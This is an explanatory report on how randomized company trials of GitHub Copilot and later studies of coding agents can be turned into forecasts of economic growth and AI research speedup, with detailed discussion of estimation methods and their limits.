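# Forecasting the effects of AI coding tools on the economy and on AI research from company productivity trials

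## What the company trials measured and what forecasters want to know

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete or edit software. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer each ran a randomized trial of an early tool, GitHub Copilot. Each company gave the tool to randomly chosen developers first and made the rest wait. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled the three trials and estimated that developers who used the tool completed about 26% more tasks.

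In these trials, a "task" is a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a developer submits for review. The researchers counted pull requests per developer per week. Some forecasters want to use the result to estimate how much AI will add to a country's output, and others to estimate how much faster AI will improve once AI researchers have tools like these. The trials measured neither quantity. To get from pull requests to either one, a forecaster needs several further estimates, each with its own error.

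### How software gets made

A developer writes lines of code in text files. Every so often she records a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which she can later undo. When she finishes a piece of work, such as a bug fix or a new feature, she submits a pull request. Colleagues read it, perhaps ask for changes, and eventually merge it into the main version of the project. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that users can install.

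In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat software development as a production line on which each stage assembles the output of the stage before. Lines of code make up files, a commit bundles changes to those files, a pull request contains one or more commits, and many pull requests build up a project, which is then released. Every stage also needs other work, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding on a design, which faster typing does not directly speed up.

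A pull request therefore comes fairly late in development, though before customers see anything. The review process also differs between firms. According to the online appendix by Cui and colleagues, a pull request at Microsoft triggers automatic builds and tests, and then at least one colleague must approve it. At Accenture, the change usually goes into a client's live system, where mistakes do more harm, so it must pass several rounds of review. Before the trials, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, so the researchers use percentage changes within each company. A 26% rise still corresponds to quite different amounts of software at the two companies.

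### Three generations of tools

The trials tested autocomplete. GitHub released Copilot to the public in June 2022, after a year of technical preview, and that version suggested code as the developer typed. Developers accepted or ignored each suggestion, so they had typed or approved every line. Microsoft began its trial that September, nearly three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Chatbots came next, and many developers pasted code back and forth between a chat window and their editor. Interactive agents, which Demirer and colleagues call "sync" agents, followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the code and revises its work while she watches and approves. Claude Code and Cursor are examples. Autonomous, or "async", agents arrived within months, and GitHub launched its own on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns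 a task to the agent as she would to a colleague, and it works alone on a machine in the cloud and submits a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues note that the boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurry, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way depending on how closely the developer supervises.

This history complicates the trials' measure of output as well as their estimate. Autocomplete speeds up the first stage of software production, and any gain has to carry through the later stages before it results in an extra pull request, whereas an autonomous agent produces the pull request itself. The number of pull requests was a reasonable measure of a developer's finished work in 2023, but in 2026 it may partly reflect how many tasks she assigned to agents.

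### Why a company trial is good evidence, and where it stops

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers, comparing each engineer with herself in other weeks and adjusting for time spent coding. The comparison across weeks accounts for lasting differences in skill or role. These could distort a simple comparison of Copilot users with non-users, because keen users might have been better programmers to begin with, or worked on projects with more routine code. An engineer may also use Copilot most in her busiest weeks, when she does more of everything. The adjustment for coding time corrects for this only as far as measured coding time captures how hard she was working.

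Random assignment tends to even out all such differences, including the ones nobody thought of. Before the Microsoft trial, the developers assigned to get Copilot averaged 0.87 pull requests a week and the others averaged 0.86. If two groups that similar later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the most likely cause. Random assignment is less reliable in small groups. Accenture's trial had only 320 developers, and before it began, those assigned to get the tool were already making 3.64 commits a week, compared with 2.56 for the rest.

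Surveys have a different weakness, because people judge their own speed badly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. According to IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and should not be assumed to apply to later ones. The misjudgment seems more general, and people can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the laboratory exercise behind *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), participants guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, but the measured increase was 55.8%.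 Company surveys have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

That laboratory exercise also used random assignment, so its measured speedup is credible for the task it tested. But the participants all did the same programming task, and none had to wait for a reviewer or fit new code into an old, poorly understood system. Mert Demirer, one of the economists who analyzed the company trials, called this kind of test "an artificial setting" in an interview for Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The company trials are preferable mainly because their developers were doing their ordinary jobs.

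The trials were limited mostly by what they measured. The researchers knew how many pull requests developers completed, but not whether customers ever used the result. They never saw the code, though at Microsoft they had indirect signs of its quality, such as how often reviewers approved a change (slightly more often with Copilot). The trials ran for two to eight months before everyone got access, so they provide little evidence about effects over several years. The companies had designed them to settle a business decision, and Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the waiting group were asking for the tool.

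Even a better-designed trial would only compare developers with and without a tool inside one firm. Once every firm has the tool, software gets cheaper, customers may want more or different software, and companies may hire more or fewer developers. A forecast for the whole economy depends on these changes, but random assignment within Microsoft cannot measure them.

### Productivity, levels and growth

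Economists use "productivity" for two ratios. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, capital as well as labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains the difference in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* with three imaginary trench-digging companies. Alice employs ten people with shovels. Bob employs two and has an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Carlos has the same staff and machine as Bob but runs the business better.

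| Company | Workers | Excavator (cost in workers) | Miles dug per day | Miles per worker | Miles per unit of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carlos | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but his TFP is the same because he has only replaced spending on wages with spending on a machine. Only Carlos produces more from the same total inputs.

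The 26% estimate is closer to the labour measure because it is output per developer, with no deduction for the cost of the tool. (It is also per week rather than per hour, so a forecaster has to assume that hours stayed the same.) If a team costs $1 million a year and a $20,000 tool raises its output by 26%, output per dollar rises by about 23.5% (1.26/1.02 ≈ 1.235). If the tool costs $260,000, output per dollar does not rise at all. The distinction hardly matters for a cheap autocomplete subscription, but it could matter for agents that run for hours on rented computers.

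National statistics separate labour productivity from TFP. In BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labour productivity in private US business outside farming grew 2.2% in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points of that, additional capital per hour 0.9, and a more skilled workforce 0.4 (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). Spending on computers during an AI boom can raise the capital contribution well before any effect appears in TFP.

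A second distinction, which causes more trouble in practice, is between raising the *level* of output once and raising its *growth rate* permanently. Suppose AI lifts an economy's annual growth from 2% to 2.15%, either for ten years or permanently. The two cases look identical for the first decade, by the end of which output is about 1.5% higher than it would have been without AI. If growth then returns to 2%, output stays about 1.5% higher, but if growth remains at 2.15%, the gap reaches about 4.5% after thirty years and keeps widening.

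Most economic forecasts built on task studies are of the first kind. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects that AI's boost to annual US growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then shrink to less than 0.04 points. The paper projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035. Published comparisons often print annual and cumulative figures side by side, and readers can easily confuse them. The table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast both as 0.07 points a year and as 0.7% over ten years. Reading the 0.7% as an annual rate would overstate his forecast tenfold.

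### The economic chain

To forecast national output from the trials, a forecaster starts with the 26% estimate and adjusts it for current tools, because the trials tested the 2022 version of Copilot. Next she estimates how much of the extra code ends up in released software. She then converts the gain in software into a gain for the whole economy using the affected work's share of GDP, a step for which economists use Hulten's theorem. Finally, she spreads the gain over the years that firms will take to adopt the tools.

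Few forecasters take every step. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that projects the effects of policy on the US economy and budget. He lists the 26% estimate among results from seven studies of AI at work, settles on an average labour cost saving of about 25%, and assumes it will grow to 40% as the tools improve. He also includes a schedule for adoption, but no separate step for work that never reaches a customer, so he counts all the time saved on a task as a cost saving.

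The people who use such forecasts mostly work on public budgets and interest rates. In very preliminary work, Arnon estimates that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the budget projections Congress uses, already includes an effect from AI. CBO (2026) lists generative AI adoption among the things supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) put the effect at a tenth of a percentage point of extra output a year. According to the same article, the Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, then its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, were citing an expected AI boost as a reason for lower interest rates.

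Even a tenth of a point matters, because deficits are very sensitive to growth. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* finds that the growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. Growth assumptions also vary widely. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a Yale team's scenario in which productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. That increase is about seven times the one CBO projects, although the Yale team was exploring a possibility.

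### The research chain

The other calculation begins with coding output inside an AI company. The forecaster uses it to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's total useful output when computing power stays fixed. Code is only part of that output, because researchers also choose experiments and interpret results. The forecaster then estimates the AI progress speedup, the factor by which the tools multiply the overall pace of AI progress. That pace also depends on computing power, and researchers who work faster do not automatically get more computers for their experiments.

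This chain can also start from data other than the company trials. Thomas Kwa of METR starts from Anthropic's reported code output in 2026, though he warns that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion about researcher uplift. Unlike the economic chain, this one ends in a change in a growth rate, since a speedup of 2 means two years' worth of progress every year for as long as the speedup lasts. The two calculations could eventually become linked, because better AI might speed up innovation across the economy. Arnon leaves that possibility out of his model and lists it as a limitation.

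METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, shows how far staff estimates of their own productivity can differ from the pace of model improvement. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while benchmark scores for the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence and pointed out that a gain for an individual is not the same as acceleration across a company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

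AI companies and their outside reviewers use the research chain to decide how urgently they need stronger safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. He promised an analysis of where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing such risks, which include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already.

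## Reading the 26% estimate

Both calculations start from the same estimate, 26.08%, which is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Chance alone could easily have moved it by ten percentage points in either direction. The estimate also measures the gain in output among developers who adopted the tool, so a forecaster who needs a cost saving, or an average over a whole workforce, has to convert it first.

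### How the companies ran the trials

Microsoft's trial started in the first week of September 2022 with 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. Microsoft gave a random half of them access to Copilot, randomizing 616 individually and the other 1,130 by team, with about six people to a team. It emailed the developers with access an invitation to sign up, which presented Copilot as a way to be more productive, and did not contact the rest.

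Cui and colleagues report that only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent reminders on February 15 and 28, 2023, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. In April the company ended the trial early and gave everyone access to Copilot. So the two groups worked in nearly the same way for most of the trial, and there were only a few weeks when a large share of one group used Copilot and almost nobody in the other did.

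Accenture began its trial in the last week of July 2023 with 320 developers in its Southeast Asian offices and gave 61.3% of them access to the tool. It promoted the tool more than Microsoft did, with optional online training and encouragement from managers. Adoption levelled off at just over 60% within two months, and the trial ran until December, as planned.

The electronics manufacturer had no lasting comparison group because it invited all 3,054 of its developers during September and October 2023 and randomized only the order of the invitations. According to Cui and colleagues' public registry entry for the trial, the company split 432 teams into six weekly batches, so a team in the last batch waited only about six weeks longer than a team in the first.

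The researchers then dropped people who were not software developers, people who had left or changed organizations, and a few who had started using Copilot too soon. That left 1,521 developers at Microsoft, 316 at Accenture and 3,030 at the manufacturer, or 4,867 in all.

### From an offer to an effect on users

The companies randomly assigned access to Copilot, but each developer decided whether to use it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. Cui and colleagues instead use the random assignment as an "instrument", something that changes whether people use the tool and affects their output in no other way.

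In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in output between developers with and without access by the difference in their rates of use. Suppose developers with access complete 4% more pull requests than those without, and 20% of them use the tool while nobody in the other group does. If the offer had no effect on developers who ignored it, the users produced the whole difference, and their output must have risen by 4%/0.2 = 20%. The 4% is the effect of offering access (the intent-to-treat effect), and the 20% increase is the effect on users (the local average treatment effect).

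The same calculation applies to the real figures. Over Microsoft's first 29 weeks, developers with access completed 3.91% more pull requests, and the estimated effect on users was 22.19%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average gap in use of only about 18 percentage points, though 44.2% of the invited developers had signed up by the end. At Accenture the figures were 9.41% and 18.65%, which implies an average gap of about 50 points.

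This method assumes that offering developers Copilot affected their output only by getting them to use it. One email probably didn't change how hard anyone at Microsoft worked. Accenture's training sessions and encouragement from managers might have, and the division would include any such effect in Copilot's estimated effect. The estimate also averages over people who quit, because the researchers count a developer as a user from the first time she tries Copilot, even if she later gives it up.

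Dividing by a small gap also magnifies chance errors. *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation* (Coussens and Spiess, 2021) gives a formula for a simple case, in which the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is inversely proportional to the gap. If only 10% of the invited developers use the tool, the standard error is ten times what it would be if they all did, and if 40% use it, two and a half times.

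For the 26% estimate, Cui and colleagues weight each week by the gap in Copilot adoption between the two groups instead of picking a cut-off date, so weeks with a wide gap count most. The Microsoft data run into 2024, long after the company gave everyone access. By January 2024, 75.6% of the group given access first and 64.0% of the other group had adopted Copilot, so comparing them by then could reveal little about the tool's effect.

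To see how much the weights can matter, suppose a trial has a gap of 10 points for 24 weeks and then 40 points for six. Without weights, the estimate is the sum of the weekly differences in output divided by the sum of the gaps, so the two periods have equal influence (24 × 10 = 6 × 40). With weights, the last six weeks have 80% of the influence. At Microsoft, the weeks around March 2023, just after the reminders, count most.

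Coussens and Spiess studied a closely related method that weights people instead of weeks. They found that it usually makes estimates more precise, but if some people gain more than others, it also changes whose effect is being estimated. The same caution applies to weighting weeks, because Copilot may have improved during the trial, and a developer who signed up after a third email may differ from one who signed up in September.

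Cui and colleagues report in their appendix that weighting raised the estimated effect on users at Microsoft from 10.53% (standard error 24.82) to 27.38% (standard error 12.88). For the three companies together, the unweighted estimate was 18.73% (standard error 15.1), which chance could explain even if Copilot had no effect. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an early preview of the Microsoft and Accenture work, put the gain at 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture, depending on the method. Those results, too, were statistically significant only with the weights.

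The researchers registered the study in October 2024, after the trials were over, so they had not committed to a weighting scheme before they could see the data. That is a fair reason for scepticism, but the scheme has a sound statistical basis, and the unweighted Microsoft estimate is so imprecise that it hardly contradicts the weighted one. The better estimate therefore seems to be 26%, though a reasonable alternative gave 19%.

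### The results company by company

The weighted estimates of the effect on users are below, in percent, with standard errors in brackets. A build is an attempt to compile the code into a program that runs. The researchers had no commit or build data from the manufacturer.

| Measure | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 27.4 (12.9) | 17.9 (18.7) | 54.0 (42.6) | 26.1 (10.3) |
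| Commits | 18.3 (11.3) | −4.5 (21.9) | no data | 13.6 (10.0) |
| Builds | 23.2 (14.2) | 92.4 (26.8) | no data | 38.4 (12.6) |
| Share of builds that succeed | −1.3 (4.2) | −17.4 (7.1) | no data | −5.5 (3.6) |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. For the pooled 26% estimate, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Without pooling, only Microsoft's pull request estimate has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly (2% to 53%).

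The results are this imprecise, even with thousands of developers, partly because pull requests are rare. Individual developers completed none in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. A 27% gain at Microsoft is about one extra pull request per developer every four weeks. At Accenture, where the baseline was 0.13 a week, an 18% gain is about one extra every ten months, and a five-month trial can't measure an effect that small precisely.

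The pooled 26% figure is an average of the three companies' estimates, each weighted by one over its squared standard error. The weights are 1/12.88² ≈ 0.0060 for Microsoft, 1/18.72² ≈ 0.0029 for Accenture and 1/42.63² ≈ 0.0006 for the manufacturer. Microsoft therefore gets about 64% of the total weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, even though the manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers. Since the Microsoft estimate relies heavily on data from the weeks around March 2023, the 26% mostly measures what Copilot did at Microsoft in early 2023. Citing it as a finding from nearly 5,000 developers at three companies overstates its breadth.

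Cui and colleagues warn in the abstract of the version published in *Management Science* that each experiment is noisy and that results vary between them. The variation may itself be noise. The manufacturer's estimate is 36 points higher than Accenture's, but that difference has a standard error of about 47 points. The true effects may also differ between companies. Accenture's developers probably work in a wider range of programming languages, including niche ones that Copilot handles less well. Some of them may also have used the tool mainly to satisfy their managers, whereas Microsoft's developers could sign up because they expected to benefit. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

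The 26% rise in pull requests may not mean 26% more software, because commits rose by only 14%. If both estimates are right, the average pull request contained about 10% fewer commits, and part of the gain could come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this (the interval for commits runs from −6% to 33%), but they don't rule it out.

### Evidence for a smaller effect

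Accenture had begun an earlier trial in Southeast Asia in April 2023, but that same month it announced 19,000 layoffs, which removed 42% of the participants. Accenture abandoned the trial, and Microsoft, considering it over, did not keep full records of who used Copilot. The researchers analyzed the 204 remaining developers, assuming that nobody in the comparison group had used the tool before October. They found that users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points.

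Including this trial lowers the pooled estimate from 26.1% to 21.3%, with an interval of about 2% to 41%. The researchers leave it out of their main figure because of the missing records. They call the estimate conservative because unrecorded use in the comparison group would make the measured effect too small. That is true of the effect's size, but correcting a negative estimate for unrecorded use would push it further below zero, so the missing data are not a reason to think the true result was better. A forecaster has little reason to ignore the trial altogether, and 21% is at least as defensible a starting point as 26%.

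A bigger challenge to the 26% estimate comes from an analysis of the same developers that doesn't use the lottery. Cui and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she first used Copilot with the change among colleagues who had not yet started. By that method, pull requests rose only 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7. This estimate is far more precise because it uses everyone who adopted the tool, whenever they did so. It can be wrong if people tend to start using Copilot when their workload is changing anyway, for example when they move to a new project.

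The two methods also cover different people: the lottery measures the effect on developers who used the tool because they were invited early, while the before-and-after comparison includes all users. The comparison gave a much lower figure than the lottery at Microsoft (7.6% against 27.4%) but a much higher one at Accenture (52.7% against 17.9%), so there is no single bias to correct for. The lottery is still the more credible method, but 6.2% lies near the bottom of its confidence interval, so it does not rule out an effect that small.

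The comparison without the lottery is also weak evidence that people need time to learn the tool. It showed a gain of about 2% in a developer's first three months and 11% after that. The lottery-based estimates were about 32% for both periods, but their standard errors of around 20 points were too large to detect a change of this size.

Other studies also give reason to lower the estimate. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports in its literature review that some randomized trials of AI tools among developers doing their normal work found a significant rise in merged pull requests, while others found no significant change. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled studies of generative AI across many kinds of work and put the average gain at about 17%. Less precise estimates tended to be larger,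 as one would expect if researchers are more likely to publish significant results. One standard correction for this cut the average to 7.4%, though another left it at about 17%.

Such a correction is meant for results like the Copilot estimate. Its standard error is 10.3 points, so an estimated gain has to exceed about 20% to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 12%, a trial this noisy would usually produce no significant result, and any significant estimate of a gain would overstate the true gain by more than half.

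### Quality, and who gained most

More pull requests are worth less if the code is worse. Of the measures available at Microsoft, only the approval rate moved clearly. It is the share of a pull request's reviewers who approve it, and it rose by about 10% of its starting value, from 60% to roughly 66%. The other measures, such as the number of review comments and the hours until a change went in, were too noisy to interpret. (The estimate for comments was a 23% rise with a standard error of 28.)

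Accenture's results are less reassuring, because builds nearly doubled but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers may have been compiling the code after accepting suggestions to see whether they worked. That is a reasonable way to use autocomplete, but it would make the number of builds a poor measure of output. Neither company's data show whether Copilot's code caused more problems months later.

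Less experienced developers seem to have gained more. The researchers split Microsoft's developers at the median time with the company, which was between two and four years. Pull requests rose 39% among the newer half and 13% among the longer-serving half. By job level, the gains were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. These gaps are large, but chance could explain either one. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to try Copilot and then drop it, which may explain part of the gap by time with the company.

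The effect of offering access differed more clearly. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised newer developers' pull requests by about 15% and lowered those of longer-serving developers by about 5%, a difference too large to put down to chance. This difference reflects both how the tool affected the developers who used it and how many used it, since newer developers were also more likely to take up the offer. The 26% estimate is an average over Microsoft's mix of staff, so a team made up mostly of longer-serving developers might have gained much less.

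### Turning an output gain into a time saving

Forecasting models usually use the reduction in a task's cost, whereas the trials measured how much more people completed. If a developer completes 1.26 pull requests in the time she used to need for one, each takes 1/1.26 = 0.79 of the old time. The time saving is therefore 0.26/1.26, or about 21%. In general, an output gain of *g* corresponds to a time saving of *g*/(1 + *g*).

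| Output gain | Time saving |
|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% |
| 26% | 20.6% |
| 46% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 66.7% |

Published results may give either the fall in completion time or the gain in output, often without a clear label. Cui and colleagues, for instance, describe the result of the earlier laboratory exercise as a fall in completion time. A 55.8% fall in completion time is a 126% gain in output, so the gap between the laboratory and the companies is 126% against 26%, not 56% against 26%.

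Arnon mixes up output gains and cost savings. The table behind his 25% labour cost saving is headed "cost savings", but it lists the 26% rise in output without converting it, alongside other rises in output and speed. It also includes an 8% rise in job applicants' chances of getting hired, which is not a cost saving. If his 25% were really an output gain, the saving would be 20%. His formula multiplies the saving by the share of the economy affected, so his projected gain of 1.5% by 2035 would fall in proportion, to about 1.2%.

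An error of a fifth is tolerable in a forecast this uncertain, but the error grows quickly with the size of the gain. Treating a doubling of output as a 100% cost saving implies that software costs nothing to produce, and treating a tripling the same way implies a 200% saving, which is impossible. Forecasters who carry this habit over from autocomplete to agents will therefore make much larger mistakes.

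The 21% saving applies to all the working time behind a pull request, including meetings and reviews, because the trials counted pull requests per week. If a developer spends half her week writing code and only that half gets faster, coding time per pull request must fall by about 41% to save 21% overall. In this example, a forecaster can apply 21% to developers' whole wage bill or 41% to the part that pays for coding, but applying 21% to the coding part alone would halve the estimated effect.

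### Effect on users or effect of offering access

For Microsoft and Accenture together, in the weeks before the comparison groups got Copilot, offering access raised pull requests by 4.7% (standard error 3.6). The effect on those who used it in the same weeks was about four times as large, at 20.2% (standard error 14.4).

A manager deciding in 2022 whether to buy Copilot for everyone needed the smaller estimate, which includes non-users, because many of the licences she paid for would have gone unused. If the vendor had charged only for actual use, the effect on users would have been the better guide even in 2022. Cui and colleagues prefer the effect on users because adoption rose quickly during and after the trials, so an estimate diluted by early non-users would soon be out of date.

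Adoption has since risen far above the level in any of the trials. JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% daily. When adoption is that high, the effect of offering a tool is close to the effect on its users. At 90% adoption, a 26% effect on users would average about 23% across the workforce.

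That multiplication assumes that late adopters gain as much as early ones. The trials measured the effect only on developers whom an invitation persuaded to use the tool in 2022 and 2023, when 30% to 40% of developers never tried it. Those who held out may have had less to gain. But they might gain more if the early users were people who write little code and had time to read their email. Cui and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot tell which is right.

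The effect on users is the right input for a forecast that accounts for adoption separately, however wide adoption is. Arnon, for example, multiplies the saving by the share of suitable work for which firms have adopted AI so far. If he had started with the effect of offering access, he would have counted non-users twice, once in the trial estimate and again in the adoption schedule.

### From a headline to a range

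The table lists the main candidates for a starting number, each with its 95% interval. The ranges of time savings come from converting each end of the interval separately, because the formula reduces high values more than low ones.

| Estimate | Output gain | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on users, main estimate | 26% (6 to 46) | 21% (6 to 32) |
| Effect on users, with the abandoned trial | 21% (2 to 41) | 18% (2 to 29) |
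| Effect on users, weeks unweighted | 19% (−11 to 48) | 16% (−12 to 33) |
| Before-and-after comparison, no lottery | 6% (3 to 10) | 6% (3 to 9) |
| Effect of offering access, early weeks | 5% (−2 to 12) | 4% (−2 to 10) |

The last row estimates a different effect and is relevant only to forecasts about the first months of a voluntary rollout. The other alternatives are all lower than the main estimate, so an output gain of about 20%, with a range from a few percent to the mid-forties, is a better summary of the trials than 26% alone. A 20% output gain is equivalent to a time saving of about 17%. The range covers only the uncertainty about autocomplete at these companies in 2022 and 2023. A forecast about the agents of 2026 needs a wider range and probably a different central estimate.

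## Adjusting the estimate for coding agents

The company trials tested autocomplete, but a forecaster in 2026 needs an estimate for agents. The best option is to drop the trial estimate and start from studies of agents, although these disagree widely and most lack random assignment. The forecaster could also keep the trial estimate as a minimum, assuming that newer tools can only be better, or scale it up by the measured difference between autocomplete and agents.

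### Is 26% a floor?

A coding agent could leave a developer worse off than autocomplete alone, even though she can still use autocomplete and ignore the agent when it slows her down. To do that, she has to notice the slowdown, and METR's randomized trial of early 2025 suggests that people often don't.

The developers in that trial took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means their output per hour fell by about 16% (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84). They believed AI had sped them up, so they had no reason to stop using it. METR's paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) explains that the developers chose the tasks themselves from their own open-source projects. They completed 246 tasks, in projects where they had five years' experience on average, according to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming.

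These developers knew their code extremely well, and Microsoft's longer-serving developers also seemed to gain less from autocomplete. The result is therefore compatible with large gains for other developers, but it does show that no particular team can count on a 26% gain.

The slowdown had probably disappeared by the end of 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These central estimates correspond to output gains of 22% and 4%.

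METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would forbid it for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant said he avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

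Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and an agent halves the time for half of them but doesn't change the time for the rest. The true time saving is 25%. If developers withhold a fifth of their tasks from the trial, all of them tasks the agent would speed up, the trial includes 30 helped tasks for every 50 unhelped ones and measures a saving of about 19%. That bias is moderate, but losing the keenest developers altogether could matter more, and the trial has no data on them.

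Developers also often worked on something else while an agent ran, so some found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. Others completed fewer of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one completed none. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments and tests with fixed tasks.

### The same method applied to each generation

To scale the trial estimate, a forecaster needs a study that measures old and new tools in the same way. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They dated each developer's first use of a tool from either Microsoft's records or public traces. For Claude Code, for example, they looked for the first time a developer saved a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool reads when it starts.

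They then matched each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks and who was active on the same date one year earlier. Requiring activity on that date matters because people tend to try new tools when they start a burst of work. Going back a year helps because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

For each pair, the researchers compared how much output rose relative to the developer's own average before adoption. They prefer the estimates for weeks 21 to 30, after the novelty has worn off. The table gives these in percent, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows, for products without AI, are a check on the method.

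| Product adopted | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | 35.9 (2.9) | 11.0 (2.7) |
| Interactive agents (2025) | 109.1 (2.7) | 65.5 (2.3) |
| Autonomous agents (2025) | 33.6 (2.1) | 71.8 (5.6) |
| GitHub Pro | 14.2 (10.9) | −23.4 (15.0) |
| Docker | 23.3 (3.8) | 22.1 (3.8) |

Adding up the commit column gives the headline gains of roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. The same sum for pull requests is 148%. The gains shrink further by the time software reaches users, as the next section explains. No group of developers went through the whole sequence, so the total combines gains among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with gains among different people who adopted agents in 2025.

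If people adopt new tools when they are about to work harder, the method should also find apparent gains from GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub subscription, and Docker, a program that packages software together with everything it needs to run. GitHub Pro's long-run effect on commits is indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate is imprecise because it had only about 1,200 adopters. Docker adopters made 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real effect of Docker, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that such bias could plausibly contribute. Subtracting it still leaves a gain of about 86% for interactive agents.

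This check supports the agent results much better than the autocomplete ones. Docker's apparent effect on pull requests is twice that of autocomplete, and its effect on the number of files changed is also larger (68% against 51%). Only the agents have much larger effects than the comparison products at every stage of production, though Demirer and colleagues write that AI tools in general do.

The averages also overstate the gain in total output because they count every developer equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The typical adopter of an agent made just two or three public commits a week beforehand, so small absolute changes can strongly affect the average. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.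 Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output, instead of equally, lowers the average from about 118% to 70%. Even 70% may be too high for full-time professionals. In a separate calculation that divided developers into tenths by activity, the busiest tenth made only 12% more commits and 9% more pull requests.

The effect of coding agents also varies by product, so a single estimate averages over large differences. Commits rose 199% among adopters of Claude Code but only 43% among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent, whose pull requests rose 21%, about as much as Docker's.

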